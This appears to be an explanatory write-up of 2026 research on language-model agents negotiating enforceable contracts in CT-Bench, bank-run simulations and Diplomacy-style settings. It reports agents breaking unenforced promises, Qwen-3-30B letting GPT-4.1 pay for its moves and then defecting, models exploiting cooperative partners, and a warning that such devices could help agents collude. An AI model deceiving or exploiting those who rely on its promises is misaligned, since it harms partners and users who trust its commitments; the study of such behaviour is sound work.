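Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, studied agreements in which one player may have to help first and wait for its reward. In their benchmark, CT-Bench, two players called Red and Blue cross a four-by-four board from the top left corner to the bottom right. The start and the goal are green, half of the other squares are red, and half are blue. Entering a square uses up a chip of its color. Red begins with 14 red and 2 green chips, and Blue with 14 blue and 2 green.

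A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing. The shortest route takes six moves. A player who spends chips on all six has 10 chips left and scores 20 + 50 = 70. Together the players can score at most 140.

In the main version, the players can't hand over chips directly. They can only promise to pay for a certain number of each other's moves. A player may later refuse to pay, for example because its partner has already paid for everything that player needed.

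The researchers also let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, in one of three forms:

- In a program contract, the players agree on which squares each will pay for. A judge model turns this into a structured list, both players confirm it, and a program then moves the chips automatically.
- In a text contract, they negotiate in the same way, but the agreement stays in ordinary language. The judge rereads the conversation at every move and decides whether the agreement covers it.
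- In a points contract, each player may promise the other up to 20 of its final points if it reaches the goal. The contract doesn't oblige anybody to pay for a move.

Six models from 2025 were told to be selfish and played copies of themselves on 80 boards. Promises made outside the contract were not enforced, and the first column of figures shows how often the models broke them. Joint reward is given as a share of the 140-point maximum.

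| Contract | Unenforced promises broken | Joint reward | Games in which both finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 77% | 60% |
| Program | 29% | 89% | 79% |
| Text | 33% | 75% | 57% |
| Points | 30% | 78% | 62% |

The program contract helped even though the models remained almost as unreliable as before. They made 38% fewer arrangements that relied on unenforced promises. In the most extreme case, Qwen-3-30B broke 94% of its unenforced promises with or without the program contract, but the share of its games in which both copies finished rose from 26% to 68% with it.

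In another version of the game, players swapped chips on the spot, so nobody had to trust a promise. There the program contract raised the joint reward by only 3 points instead of 12, from 81% to 84%, so enforcement helps most when one side has to go first.

On the 20 boards where each player needed exactly two chips from the other, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a program contract and 46% with a text contract. Both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so the players still had to make further deals. They proposed half as many with text contracts as with program contracts. When they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract in their reasoning 94% of the time under text contracts, compared with 74% under program contracts. An incomplete agreement can apparently do harm by making the parties think they have already settled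 the matter.

### When only one player needs help

On half of the boards, Red could reach the goal alone while Blue needed at least one red chip. Without a contract, no model got both players to earn more than they could have alone on any of these boards. With contracts, this happened in 6% to 10% of games, depending on the form of the contract.

The program contract raised Blue's average score by 68% but didn't significantly change Red's. In 49% of these contracts, the two players agreed to pay for equal numbers of squares, which gains nothing for a player that already has a six-move route. If Red pays for one of Blue's moves and Blue pays for one of Red's, Red still ends up with 10 chips. To profit, Red would have to find a route through more blue squares and have Blue pay for them, and the models rarely worked this out.

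A points contract makes it simpler to pay Red for its help. On one board, two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiated over a single red chip that Blue needed. Red opened by demanding 20 of Blue's points, Blue offered 5, and they settled on 18. If both then take six-move routes, and Red pays for one of Blue's moves, the scores are:

| Agreement | Red's score | Blue's score |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 70 | 0 |
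| Blue pays 5 points | 65 + 5 = 70 | 75 − 5 = 70 |
| Blue pays 18 points | 65 + 18 = 83 | 75 − 18 = 57 |
| Blue pays 20 points | 65 + 20 = 85 | 75 − 20 = 55 |

Blue's first offer would have only equaled the value of the chip, leaving Red no reason to help. With 18 points at stake, Red doesn't need to promise anything, because helping is now in its own interest. The Nash formula that DeepMind's negotiators use would have given 20 points, the most the rules allow, because Red has a much better alternative than Blue.

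Red also gained more from bargaining when it could see how much Blue depended on it. In points contracts between copies of GPT-4.1, Red netted 12.9 points when the players could see each other's positions, chips and best routes, and 5.1 when they couldn't.

Even so, points contracts hardly raised the joint reward. GPT-4.1 signed one in every game, but both copies finished in only 46% of games, compared with 43% without contracts. A payment for helping works only if the agent notices that it should now help. More capable models might notice more often, but the program contract doesn't depend on the agent noticing.

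### Honest and dishonest partners

To see how a reliable model does against an unreliable one, Wyse and colleagues also ran 320 games between different models, all on boards where both players needed help:

| Red and Blue | Scores without a contract | Scores with a program contract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5 and 60.5 | 60.0 and 60.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 63.0 and 70.5 | 60.8 and 59.0 |
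| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 0.0 and 8.0 | 54.0 and 47.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 51.5 and 3.2 | 65.2 and 48.5 |

Without a contract, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, while GPT-4.1 kept 81 and broke 28. GPT-4.1 finished 7.5 to 9 points ahead. Since each model paid for the same number of the other's moves, the gap must come from games in which Haiku took a longer route or never reached the goal.

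The program contract eliminated GPT-4.1's lead over Haiku by lowering GPT-4.1's score by about 10 points. Haiku scored about 60 with or without the contract, so it gained no points, but in a competition the contract would have turned its clear deficit into a tie. Each score is an average over only 20 games, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Qwen-3-30B was a much worse partner, keeping only 6 of its 102 promises as Red. It let GPT-4.1 pay for its moves and then stopped cooperating, which left GPT-4.1 with almost no points. Both models did better with a program contract, and Qwen-3-30B gained nearly 14 points from being unable to cheat. It still finished well ahead of GPT-4.1, so enforcement doesn't guarantee an equal result.

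### Firm commitments and broad ones

A stricter commitment isn't necessarily more useful. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated bank runs with 15 depositors, all using the same model. A depositor who withdraws gets 1.00 per unit, and one who stays to the end gets 1.114 if the bank survives. To pay for withdrawals, the bank soon has to sell assets for 0.85 that would later be worth 1.131, so each withdrawal weakens the bank for those who stay. The researchers also simulated a borrower whose eight creditors could each demand repayment or extend their loans.

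They compared games without commitments with games with three kinds of commitment, all of which the simulation enforced. Each figure below comes from 35 games, five for each of seven models.

| Commitment | Banks that survived | Borrowers that paid their debts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 17% |
| Paid, with no way out | 54% | 51% |
| Unpaid, with exit after one round's notice | 71% | 63% |
| Coalition of depositors or creditors, with exit after notice | 74% | 57% |

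The most binding commitment helped least, but it also differed from the others in other ways. The bank or borrower had to pay for it, the payments counted as debts, and participants saw less of what others had committed. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of allowing an exit.

The results suggest that the number of participants matters. On average, depositors committed 8.9 of their 15 units under the paid version, 10.2 under the unpaid one and 11.9 in coalitions. Bank survival rose in the same order. A coalition against a leading Diplomacy player may face a similar problem, because each member wants the others to do the fighting. Two firmly bound allies may achieve less than five loosely bound ones.

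### Who reads and enforces the agreement

All of these devices need something outside the players that can observe their actions and respond. CT-Bench moves the chips itself, and gives a score of zero to a player who can't supply the chips it promised for a move under a program contract. Ng and Shen designed contracts for their marketplace in which the simulation enforces delivery and a breach carries a penalty of 6 units, twice the value of a traded unit. The program running a Diplomacy game can easily enforce a contract that lists orders, as DeepMind's experiments did.

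Agreements written in ordinary language are harder to enforce. Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves that their judge had approved under text contracts and found three errors, each a confusion between neighboring squares. That error rate is impressively low, but checking approved moves can't show how often the judge wrongly rejected one. The agreements were also unusually easy to read because the players had to name each square and color. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a detector to flag broken promises in the CICERO games, where people and programs wrote as they liked, and only about half of the flagged cases were real.

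Parties may also leave too much out of their agreements. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), two language models negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out while chance events intervene. The models added clauses for such events only when instructed to. They also broke the agreement or took advantage of a cooperative partner in 16% to 90% of the simulations. A Diplomacy contract lasting several years would need many such clauses, because a third player could capture a province that the agreement depends on. Without them, a judge would have to decide what the parties would have wanted, and each party would have a reason to argue for the interpretation that helps it win.

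### Carrying the results over to Diplomacy

The theorem in *CoopEval* requires an outcome better for every player than the original equilibrium. Diplomacy has no such outcome for all seven players, though two allies in an alliance dilemma may have one between themselves. *CoopEval* also warns that its devices could help agents collude against others, which is what alliances in Diplomacy are for.

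Selection can raise the average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 1 to 2, but it can't raise the average Diplomacy player's chance of winning. If a mediator gave two allies an advantage, that advantage would shrink or disappear once every player could use a mediator.

The points contract has no close equivalent in Diplomacy, which lacks a currency for such payments. The program contract is a much closer match because it guarantees a particular action at a particular place, just as DeepMind's contracts guarantee particular orders. It was also the form that helped most when players couldn't trust each other's promises.
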